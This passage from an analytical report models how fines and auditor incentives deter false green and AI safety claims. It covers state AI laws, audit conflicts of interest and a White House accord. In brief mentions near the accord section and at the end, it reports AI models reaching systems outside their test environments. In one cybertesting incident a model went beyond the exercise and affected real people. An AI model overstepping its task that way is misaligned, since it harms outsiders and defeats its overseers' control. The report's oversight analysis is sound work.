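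An AI developer can also make a false claim sincerely. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that its system is safe, and an audit would catch half of unsafe systems and never fail a safe one. The developer has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, so it makes the claim if the penalty is 190 or less. A developer that is only 60 per cent sure has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, so it stays silent if the penalty is above 40. A penalty of 50 therefore seems useful, since only the more confident developer would make the claim and the other would have a reason to run more tests. A penalty above 190 would deter both, even if their systems were safe.

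### Greenhushing

Some companies say less about their environmental performance than they truthfully could, which is known as greenhushing. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 executives by the consultancy South Pole, nearly a quarter said they would not publicise their emissions targets beyond the minimum. Research found that English tourism businesses told customers about only 30 per cent of their sustainability work, apparently because they feared customers would expect a worse holiday.

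In signalling models, a green company stays silent if a claim would bring no extra sales and would cost more than the company would gain in support from investors. A claim brings no extra sales when customers already think well enough of the average company to buy from it, or when they are so distrustful that no claim would persuade them. Penalties that fall only on false claims do not silence anybody in these models.

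False alarms change this, because a high enough penalty also deters honest issuers. In the running example, with a free audit and *e* at 0.1, no honest issuer uses the label if the penalty is above 90. A much lower penalty can deter them if no issuer is already using the label. Every bond then sells at 96, and a green issuer that starts using the label expects to keep 100 minus a tenth of the combined premium and penalty, which is less than 96 if the penalty is above 30. For penalties between 30 and 90, honest issuers may therefore all use the label or all avoid it, depending on what investors expect.

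An AI developer could react to heavy penalties in the same way, for instance by withholding a reassuring test result that a later test might contradict. Disclosure laws make complete silence harder, but a developer can still be vague.

### An experiment with a random inspector

In *Fool Me if You Want*, Dini tested how sellers and buyers respond to the chance of exposure. The 308 participants at the University of Bologna, mostly students, were split evenly between sellers and buyers. They traded real products such as chocolate, coffee and toothpaste, each in an ordinary and a green version. A seller who received the ordinary version could claim it was green. The green price averaged €2.45 and the ordinary price €1.72.

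An inspector checked claims with a probability of 1 per cent in some sessions and 50 per cent in others. Sellers and buyers knew the probability. If the inspector caught a false claim, the seller paid a fine of €0.60, and the buyer saw the product without the claim and at the ordinary price.

Dini's condition for honesty has the same form as the one above. Assuming half of buyers would buy, lying should become unprofitable at an average inspection rate of 33 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent for soap, which had a small premium, and 54 per cent for coffee, which had a large one. A fine of €1 would have lowered the average to 24 per cent, and one of €0.20 would have raised it to 55 per cent.

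Sellers who cared only about money should therefore have lied every time when the inspection rate was 1 per cent and hardly ever when it was 50 per cent. They actually lied 62.6 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 38.2 per cent at the higher one. The roughly one-fifth of sellers who said that ethics had guided them lied about 30 per cent of the time at both rates. For chocolate and coffee, which had the largest premiums, sellers lied between 57 and 74 per cent of the time at both rates. More frequent inspection reduced lying overall, but sellers seem to have been tempted by a large premium even when lying was likely to lose them money.

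Buyers reacted much less to the strength of inspection. Before seeing the prices, they offered an average of €2.36 for products with a green claim under weak inspection and €2.55 under strong. After seeing the prices, they bought 43.4 per cent of these products under weak inspection and 44 per cent under strong. Their guesses about which sellers would lie were close to the truth, so they weren't naive. Under weak inspection, the buyers who cared least about the environment even bought more when they expected a lie, which Dini suggests may reflect confusion.

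The inspector still protected buyers by removing false claims. Buyers purchased 70 falsely labelled products under weak inspection and 20 under strong inspection. Dini concludes that consumers cannot protect themselves, even with all the information they need, and that authorities should watch the markets with the largest premiums.

The experiment fixed prices in advance, so buyers' doubts could not lower the price of green products as they do in Henide's game. A hospital buying an AI system also has more at stake than a student buying toothpaste, and would probably consider the odds that a claim is false more carefully. But if professional buyers behaved even partly like these students, customers who only suspected a false claim would probably do little to punish developers.

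### Whether anyone punishes greenwashing

In 2020 the European Commission and national consumer authorities examined 344 green claims that looked doubtful and judged 42 per cent of them exaggerated, false or deceptive. Dini, who reports these figures, says misleading advertising has a negligible chance of being detected. Authorities often rely on consumer groups to report cases, but these groups struggle to disprove vague claims and risk a defamation suit if they try. Italy's competition authority penalised two bottled-water makers, San Benedetto in 2009 and Ferrarelle in 2012, but green claims on plastic bottles remain common there.

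*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 9,369 annual reports from Chinese listed companies for green terms and to judge whether the companies had acted on them. Companies that seemed to be greenwashing, because they sounded greener than their environmental ratings, received more environmental penalties. The penalties may not have been for the claims, since a company that pollutes illegally also has reason to talk about being green. The link was weaker for large companies and for companies that owned green assets, and Xu and colleagues suspect that these assets protect companies from penalties.

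Investors could punish greenwashers even if regulators don't. *The Price of Greenwashing* (Bose and Bouraoui, 2026) estimated US companies' emissions from their size, investment and other financial figures, and compared the estimates with what the companies reported to a federal register. Companies that reported less than the estimate later had lower profits and market values relative to their assets. The paper interprets this as punishment for deception, but a company that had really cut its emissions would also report less than the estimate. The estimates were also rough, with an average error of 13 million tonnes in a test sample, while the average company in the main sample emitted about 16 million.

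Bose and Bouraoui also cite a 2005 study by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly that points the other way. It found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value almost entirely because of legal penalties rather than damage to their reputations.

Dryden and Pulieri found higher yields on self-labelled Asian bonds. Investors demand these yields without knowing which issuers are lying, so an honest issuer that skips certification pays as much as a greenwasher. The higher yields are therefore not a penalty in the sense of *L*.

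### Fines in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now have laws that allow fines against large AI developers for false safety claims. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

California's law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, their management of that risk, or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general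 can sue for the fine.

New York punishes the same four failures. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A separate clause adds $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its registration details or to correct false information in them.

Illinois copied New York's maximum fines and also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that the state can fine developers that fail to arrange the independent audits required from 2028.

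Earlier versions of both laws allowed larger fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original text, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still displays, also allowed fines of up to $10 million.

The California amendments also exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois also has a good-faith exemption. Such exemptions protect developers that are sincerely wrong, but they also make liars harder to punish, because the attorney general has to show more than that the statement was false. Suppose the exemption cuts *e* from 0.1 to 0.02 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.25. False alarms become much rarer, but the penalty needed to deter liars in the running example triples from 10 to 30. Ideally, such an exemption would come with a higher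 maximum fine, but California lowered the maximum.

Under these laws, a large AI developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine, whereas a green bond issuer can usually disclaim responsibility for its pledge. But the developer writes the framework, so it can lower that risk by promising less. For example, it could replace "We will test every model for biological risks before release" with "We will test models where appropriate", which is harder to break. A careful developer that fears an honest mistake has the same reason as a careless developer to choose the vaguer wording, which would be a form of greenhushing.

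### What a million-dollar fine deters

Under the penalty condition with no audit fee, a fine deters lying if the premium is at most *qL*/(1 − *q*). This assumes that exposure also wipes out the premium, as it does in Henide's game, where the auditor reports before the sale. An attorney general is more likely to act after the developer has sold the product and collected the premium. If the developer keeps the premium, the fine deters lying only when the premium is at most *qL*. The table gives both limits for a fine of $1 million and compares the first with $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large frontier developer in all three states.

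| Chance of exposure (*q*) | Largest premium deterred if exposure wipes it out | Share of $500 million revenue | Largest premium deterred if the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 0.002% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $111,000 | 0.02% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | 0.2% | $500,000 |
| 90% | $9 million | 1.8% | $900,000 |

Suppose a false safety claim raises the revenue of the smallest covered developer by 1 per cent, or $5 million. If exposure wipes out that gain, a $1 million fine deters the claim only when the chance of exposure is at least 83 per cent. If the developer keeps the gain, the fine doesn't deter the claim even when exposure is certain. A $3 million fine triples the dollar figures in the table, but New York and Illinois reserve it for repeat violations.

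The maximum fine depends on how courts count violations. If ten misleading statements in one system card count as ten violations, it rises to $10 million. At a 50 per cent chance of exposure, that would deter false claims that earn a premium of up to $10 million, or 2 per cent of the threshold revenue. The leading developers earn many times the threshold, so the same fine would matter much less to them.

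The fines probably work better against omissions than against lies. Anyone can see when a developer hasn't published a framework, so *q* is close to 1, and not publishing it saves little money. A false statement about what happens inside the company may earn far more and is much harder to detect, yet all three laws set the same maximum fine for both.

### Two cases about accuracy

The state laws cover only catastrophic risk, so a false claim that a medical AI system rarely makes mistakes generally falls under older consumer protection law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software makes up something serious) of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure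 was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado had advertised the tool as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC cited testing in which it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, but again did not fine the company.

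In both cases *L* consisted of legal costs and bad publicity. *L* is higher if a company offends again, because breaking an FTC order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. A company that expects only a warning for its first false claim can still profit from that claim.

Both companies also gave officials a precise number to check. If they had said only that their products were "highly accurate", they would have been harder to challenge. Henide's issuers have only one way to claim to be green, so the game leaves out the choice between precise and vague claims. A real liar can lower *q* by choosing vaguer words, and penalties make that more attractive. Buyers could counter this by paying extra only for claims specific enough to test.

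### Harm too large to pay for

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records that the state's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine for one false statement about such a risk is $1 million, a thousandth of that sum. Even if the fine were $1 billion, many developers could not pay it, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer in the running example has assets of 30. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a penalty of 90 would be needed to keep it honest, which is three times what it can lose. No fine will deter it unless the chance of exposure rises to at least 25 per cent.

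A fine for lying, however, only has to exceed the gain from the lie, which may be far smaller than the harm, and a regulator can impose it before anyone gets hurt. A developer that could never compensate the victims of a disaster may still be able to pay a fine large enough to deter it from making false safety claims. The fine would not stop a developer from building a dangerous system if it disclosed the danger.

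Reputational damage and civil liability can in principle make up for low fines, since *L* includes every loss that follows exposure, but they would have to be very large. If a false claim is worth $50 million and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the condition requires *L* to be at least $450 million, and a first fine contributes $1 million of that.

Reputation should deter false claims best when the people deceived are customers, who can leave and warn others. Victims of an AI-assisted attack are more like people who live near a polluting factory, and Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's finding suggests that harm to such outsiders damages a company's reputation very little.

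Henide offers one anecdote about bond investors noticing a broken promise. A trust had sold green bonds to finance a new airport for Mexico City, and the government then cancelled the project. Everyone could see that the airport was not being built, but an AI developer can break a promise about internal testing without leaving such visible evidence.

Civil liability faces a similar difficulty, because victims have to find out what went wrong and show that the developer caused it. The New York and Illinois acts also expressly bar private lawsuits brought under them, so victims would have to rely on older law, such as negligence. California's act has no express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its fines.

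Rivals may be better placed to sue. Dini describes a 2021 case in which the Italian fabric maker Alcantara sued a competitor, Miko, over green claims about one of Miko's products, and the court accepted that such claims could harm Alcantara's business. AI developers have the skills to test one another's public models, and they lose sales when a competitor exaggerates, but a developer with weak claims of its own might prefer not to start a legal dispute.

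Employees know more than rivals about what happens inside a company. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, and require large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. If these protections raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 per cent, and exposure wiped out the premium earned by a false claim, a $1 million fine could deter false claims earning premiums nine times as large as before, whereas tripling the fine at the original chance of exposure would only triple the largest premium it could deter.

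## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

In Henide's condition for separation, audit accuracy, *q*, is a fixed number. In practice, the issuer of a green bond usually chooses and pays the reviewer, who wants to be hired again for the next bond. The number of false claims an audit catches therefore depends partly on what the auditor could lose by catching them.

### Shopping for a good result

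Suppose a non-green issuer can approach several auditors, each of which catches half of false claims. The issuer publishes a favourable report if it gets one and keeps the others private. Its chance of getting a certificate is 50 per cent with one auditor, 75 per cent with two and 94 per cent with four. The effective *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.06, even though none of the auditors has become less careful.

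Whether this makes lying profitable depends on which audits the issuer pays for. As shown earlier, a fee of 7 deters a liar if auditors charge every applicant, but not if they charge only those that pass. A liar that pays nothing for a failed audit can keep trying until an auditor passes it. Credit rating agencies worked largely this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of mortgage securities could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay the full fee only to those whose ratings they used.

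A fine for a false claim, however large, won't deter an issuer that can fail an audit in private and then quietly drop the claim.

Shopping can inflate results even when every reviewer is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explain why with a model of credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Suppose a security is worth 95 and two agencies estimate its value. If the security is simple, each estimate is too high or too low by 1, with equal chances. The issuer sees both and publishes the higher one. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the published figure averages 95.5. If the security is complicated and the errors are 5, the published figure averages 97.5. The more the agencies disagree, the more an issuer gains from shopping, so issuers have a reason to sell securities that are hard to assess.

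Investors who knew about the unpublished estimate could subtract 2.5 and pay the right price on average. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors instead take the published figure at face value. An AI developer's customers might well do the same, because they usually can't tell how many outside evaluators the developer approached before naming one in its system card.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model rating agencies that can deliberately inflate ratings. In their model, an agency weighs the fee it can earn today against the reputation it will lose if investors catch it inflating a rating. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer securities fail. Competition between agencies can make the market work worse, since an issuer that dislikes one agency's opinion can try another.

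### Repeat business and consulting

An auditor with a long-standing client faces much the same choice as a greenwasher. Suppose a client brings its auditor a profit of 2 a year and will stay for five more years unless it fails the audit. Failing the client would then cost the auditor 10. If the auditor passes a false claim and is found out, it loses 40 in business from other clients. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is only 4, so the auditor passes the claim. It would fail the claim only if the chance of discovery were above 25 per cent.

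A reputation for strictness can also attract clients. If investors knew which auditors were strict, they would pay more for bonds those auditors certified, and green issuers would seek out those auditors. But an auditor's strictness is about as hard to see as a bond's greenness. Investors mainly learn about it when a certified bond turns out badly, which may be years later.

Consulting work makes a client even more valuable to its auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and since 2002 US law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting. Part of the reason for the ban is that a consultant who overlooked a risk when designing a control will probably overlook it again when reviewing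 that control, even without wanting to please the client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private firm for a yearly audit and send the report to the state's pollution control board. The board certified the auditors, but the factories chose and paid them.

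The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board made several changes together:

- The board assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
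- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Re-checks suggested that the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the old results.

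These figures allow a rough estimate of *q*. If every violation that the old system's auditors reported was real, they caught 7 of every 59 offenders, or 12 per cent. At that accuracy, the fee in the running example would have to be at least 8.8 to deter false claims. Cutting missed violations by 80 per cent would raise *q* to about 0.82 and lower the minimum fee to 1.8. With a free audit, the penalty needed would fall from about 73 to about 2. (The 80 per cent applies to several pollutants, so it may not be exactly right for particulates.)

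Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the board's power to close them down. Better audits probably reduced pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could act on them, and they might have achieved little if only the factories' owners had seen them.

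The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the factories received them all together. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the factories, and the re-checks and bonus gave them a reason to measure carefully. The board later adopted random assignment across the state.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. To earn it, a site mainly had to publish a privacy policy and promise to follow it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spyware, junk email and similar problems. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, and 2.5 per cent of those without it.

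Sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than average, probably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from it. An obscure site that installs spyware may need a seal much more than a famous shop does. If 25 of 1,000 websites are untrustworthy, and 22 per cent of those buy a seal but only 10 per cent of the trustworthy sites do, about 5.3 per cent of sites with the seal are untrustworthy, compared with 2.2 per cent of those without. Henide's game can't make certified bonds worse than average in this way, because a useless audit at worst leaves them with the same mix of green and non-green as the whole market.

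A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that displayed it were slightly more trustworthy than average. Visitors who knew which seal to trust could therefore have learned something from it.

However, SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. A site can follow its privacy policy and still send its visitors junk email, so some of the seals Edelman counted as misleading may have been accurate but misunderstood by visitors.

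In 2014 the FTC alleged that in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had skipped the yearly re-check it promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Its income came from the sites it certified, and for seven years it apparently lost little by skipping these checks.

The same kind of adverse selection could affect a cheap AI safety certificate. A developer with a long record and well-known customers might not bother to get one, while a developer that customers had reason to distrust would find it well worth the price.

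### The accusations against Delve

Software companies often have to show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on how well the company protects data. Delve, a start-up, sold software that used AI to automate preparation for these audits. It quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

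On 18 March 2026, an anonymous Substack writer accused Delve of selling fake compliance. According to the technology site Analytics Drift, the writer alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8 per cent identical, down to the same grammatical errors. The writer also alleged that Delve had told customers they complied with American health privacy law and European data protection law when the evidence was fabricated.

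Delve responded that it was an automation platform and that independent auditors issued the final reports. The investment firm Insight Partners took down a website post about its investment in Delve. The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company by 9 April. Neither step proves the accusations, which were made anonymously.

Similar wording is weak evidence, because audit reports use a lot of standard text. But if 493 companies received almost the same report, a customer could learn almost nothing from it about any one of them. Even if Delve's defence is accurate, an auditor who signs a report that someone else largely wrote, using evidence that someone else collected, may be independent of the client and still have checked very little.

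If the allegations are true, *q* was close to zero. In the running example, every seller would then buy the certificate, and certified products would sell for 96, the same as products with a free label. After a fee of 2, honest sellers would keep 94, which is less than they would keep with no audits at all. Each would still have to buy a certificate if customers refused to deal with sellers without one.

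Some of Delve's customers may also have believed they were secure. A start-up that pays for a sham audit in good faith may skip real precautions because it trusts a report that lists them as already in place.

### The Illinois audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no equivalent. Their laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

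The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks and public reports. Much of this means checking whether the developer follows a framework it wrote itself, so the audit is somewhat like TRUSTe's seal. The auditor's report must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the findings. This rules out paying only for a good result, which is what makes shopping for an auditor so attractive. These rules do not clearly prevent a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor with more work. The act sets no limit on how many years an auditor can stay, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire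 another firm for the next. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest", although the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense when the material could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder to re-check the auditor's work later.

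A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can't withhold a finished report and commission a more favourable one, so the act makes shopping for a good result harder than it was for issuers of mortgage securities. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

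The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the act allows the developer to redact their copy too. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the audit provisions do not require it to give that copy to the state. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the audit readings and could compare them with its re-checks.

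Judged by that experiment, the Illinois audit keeps the main weakness of the old system, because the firm still chooses and pays its auditor. The act has no central fund, re-checks or bonus for accuracy. It fines a developer that skips the audit but sets no penalty for an auditor that misses an obvious problem.

Publication is an advantage, though. An AI auditor has to sign a report that journalists, rivals and former employees can read, and a later accident could show that the report was wrong. This may not be enough to keep auditors honest. The public could see TRUSTe's seals too, but few people could have known that TRUSTe had skipped its re-checks.

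Another concern is that AI auditors would have few clients. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor that offended one could look for others. If an auditor worked for six AI developers and earned the same from each, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, at least in the short term. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Scarcity could strengthen an auditor's position, because a developer would struggle to replace it, but it could also make a regulator reluctant to disqualify a poor auditor.

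### The White House accord

Large AI developers have also promised to hire auditors without a law that requires it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

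- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks or enters other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

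The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies had reasons to want a public promise. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

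The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

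The auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place, so a company might ask its new auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be reviewing its own work.

Avani Desai raises the same problem in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for *Fortune*. An evaluator that helped design a developer's controls might not judge them objectively, and one that agreed to a narrow scope could issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai's main criticism is that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

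Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Some of its proposals, such as minimum qualifications for assessors and accreditation where appropriate, could bring Schellman business and keep out cheaper rivals. The article's criticism of the accord is still sound, because the terms do leave these matters open. But the proposals don't go as far as the reforms tested in Gujarat. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and accept independent quality review, a form of re-check, but does not suggest that anyone other than the developer should choose or pay them. Before those reforms, Gujarat's auditors missed most violations even though the pollution board had certified them.

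The table compares the arrangements. For the accord, it relies on the published terms, which may become more detailed.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Random draw | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Developer | Developer, it seems |
| Link between pay and findings | No rule against it in the audit market | Bonus for accuracy in the second year | Forbidden | No stated rule |
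| Re-checks of the auditor | Not routine | Random sample | None required | None stated |
| Who receives the report | Regulator | Regulator | Developer in full, state and public with redactions | Board committee |

The accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system in one important respect, because its auditors report to the company's own board and have no stated duty to inform a regulator. A board committee may still find their reports useful, since directors who want to know whether the controls work have no reason to hire a lenient auditor. The problem arises when the company uses the audit to reassure outsiders. All six companies will be able to say they have an independent auditor, so customers can't use that fact to choose between them. This is a pooling equilibrium unless the companies publish findings that differ.

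### Who could do the work

Companies and officials were already arguing about who should evaluate frontier models before the accord. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety evaluators too close to the leading developers. Much of the suspicion fell on METR. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended.

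Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's safety case. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on developers for access. If a developer can respond to a critical report by offering less access next time, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. The Illinois act partly solves this by giving auditors a legal right to the material they need, but it lets the developer choose the auditor.

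Friendships and shared careers are harder to regulate. AI companies told Curi that their field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are probably true. A strict ban on former employees might replace biased experts with auditors who are impartial but don't know where to look for problems, and either bias or inexperience could lower *q*.

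Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have the skills and no wish to be lenient, so they might well catch more false claims. But they would also gain from failing a competitor's true claims, so *e*, the chance of a false alarm, would rise. A developer might also reasonably refuse to show a competitor its most valuable secrets.

A common fund would be closer to the Gujarat experiment. Illinois already requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect the money. Legislators would have to change the law before the state could spend that money on audits. The state could assign a qualified auditor to each developer at random. With only four or five qualified auditors, a developer might guess which one it would get, but it couldn't reward a friendly report with another contract.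 An assignment could last two or three years, since an auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems and each new firm with access adds a risk of leaks.

Random assignment alone would not make auditors work hard. An auditor would no longer lose future business by failing a client, but it could still save money by doing a careless audit. If discovery costs it 40, as before, and carelessness saves it 3, re-checks need to catch careless work just over 7.5 per cent of the time to make it unprofitable. A second auditor could do this by re-examining a small random share of the first auditor's work, if the developer let the first auditor keep adequate notes.

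## What an audit of AI safety can establish

Random assignment and re-checks can give an auditor a strong incentive to be honest, but they can't help it find dangers that its methods would miss. How high *q* can be depends on whether the auditor is certifying that a developer followed its stated process, that a system passed stated tests, or that the system is safe. An auditor can be very good at checking the process and still have little chance of noticing that the system is unsafe.

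### Process, test and outcome claims

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to release only models that score below 20 per cent. "We ran the test" is a process claim, which an auditor can check from records and interviews. "The model scored 12 per cent" is a test claim, which the auditor can check by rerunning the test. "The model won't help anyone make a biological weapon" is an outcome claim, which the auditor could confirm only by knowing how the model will respond to users and tools it has not yet been tested with.

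Bond researchers face the same problem. Lam and Wurgler could trace the money mostly by reading documents, but Pyrgiotakis and colleagues had to estimate the carbon that projects avoided. Showing that a bond reduced its issuer's emissions is harder still, because the company might have made the same investments without it.

| Claim | Green bond | AI system | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
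| Process | The money went to the wind farm | Staff ran the promised tests | Records and interviews |
| Test | The wind farm meets a carbon standard | The model scored below the limit | The project's data, or the model with its safeguards off |
| Outcome | Emissions fell because of the bond | The system won't cause serious harm | Knowledge of what would have happened otherwise, or of situations nobody has tried |

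Emissions at least show up in later figures, whereas a rare but catastrophic flaw in an AI system may give no clear sign before it causes a catastrophe.

A process audit helps safety-minded buyers only if unsafe systems tend to come from developers that skipped steps in their process. In the running example, 40 of 100 systems are less safe than claimed. Suppose 10 of these come from developers that skipped steps, and the other 30 from developers that followed an inadequate process. An auditor that catches 90 per cent of skipped steps exposes 9 of the 40 unsafe systems, so its accuracy is 0.9 for process but only 0.225 for safety. If every developer applies and no developer of a safe system skipped a step, the auditor certifies 91 systems, of which 31 are unsafe. Buyers who understand this pay 96.6 for a certified system, hardly more than the 96 they would pay without an audit.

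Buyers can misread claims about testing just as easily. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its ten business days of tests on whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states in the summary that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. A customer who heard only that METR had tested the model could easily assume it had done both.

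### How accurate each kind of audit can be

Process audits can be accurate if the promise is specific and the work leaves records that are hard to fake. A second auditor can examine the same records, so a regulator can estimate how much the first auditor missed, as the engineers did in Gujarat. An audit of a vague promise, such as to test models "where appropriate", has an accuracy close to zero.

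An auditor with the same model and the same test questions can check a reported score quite reliably. A claim that the model never does something is harder to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

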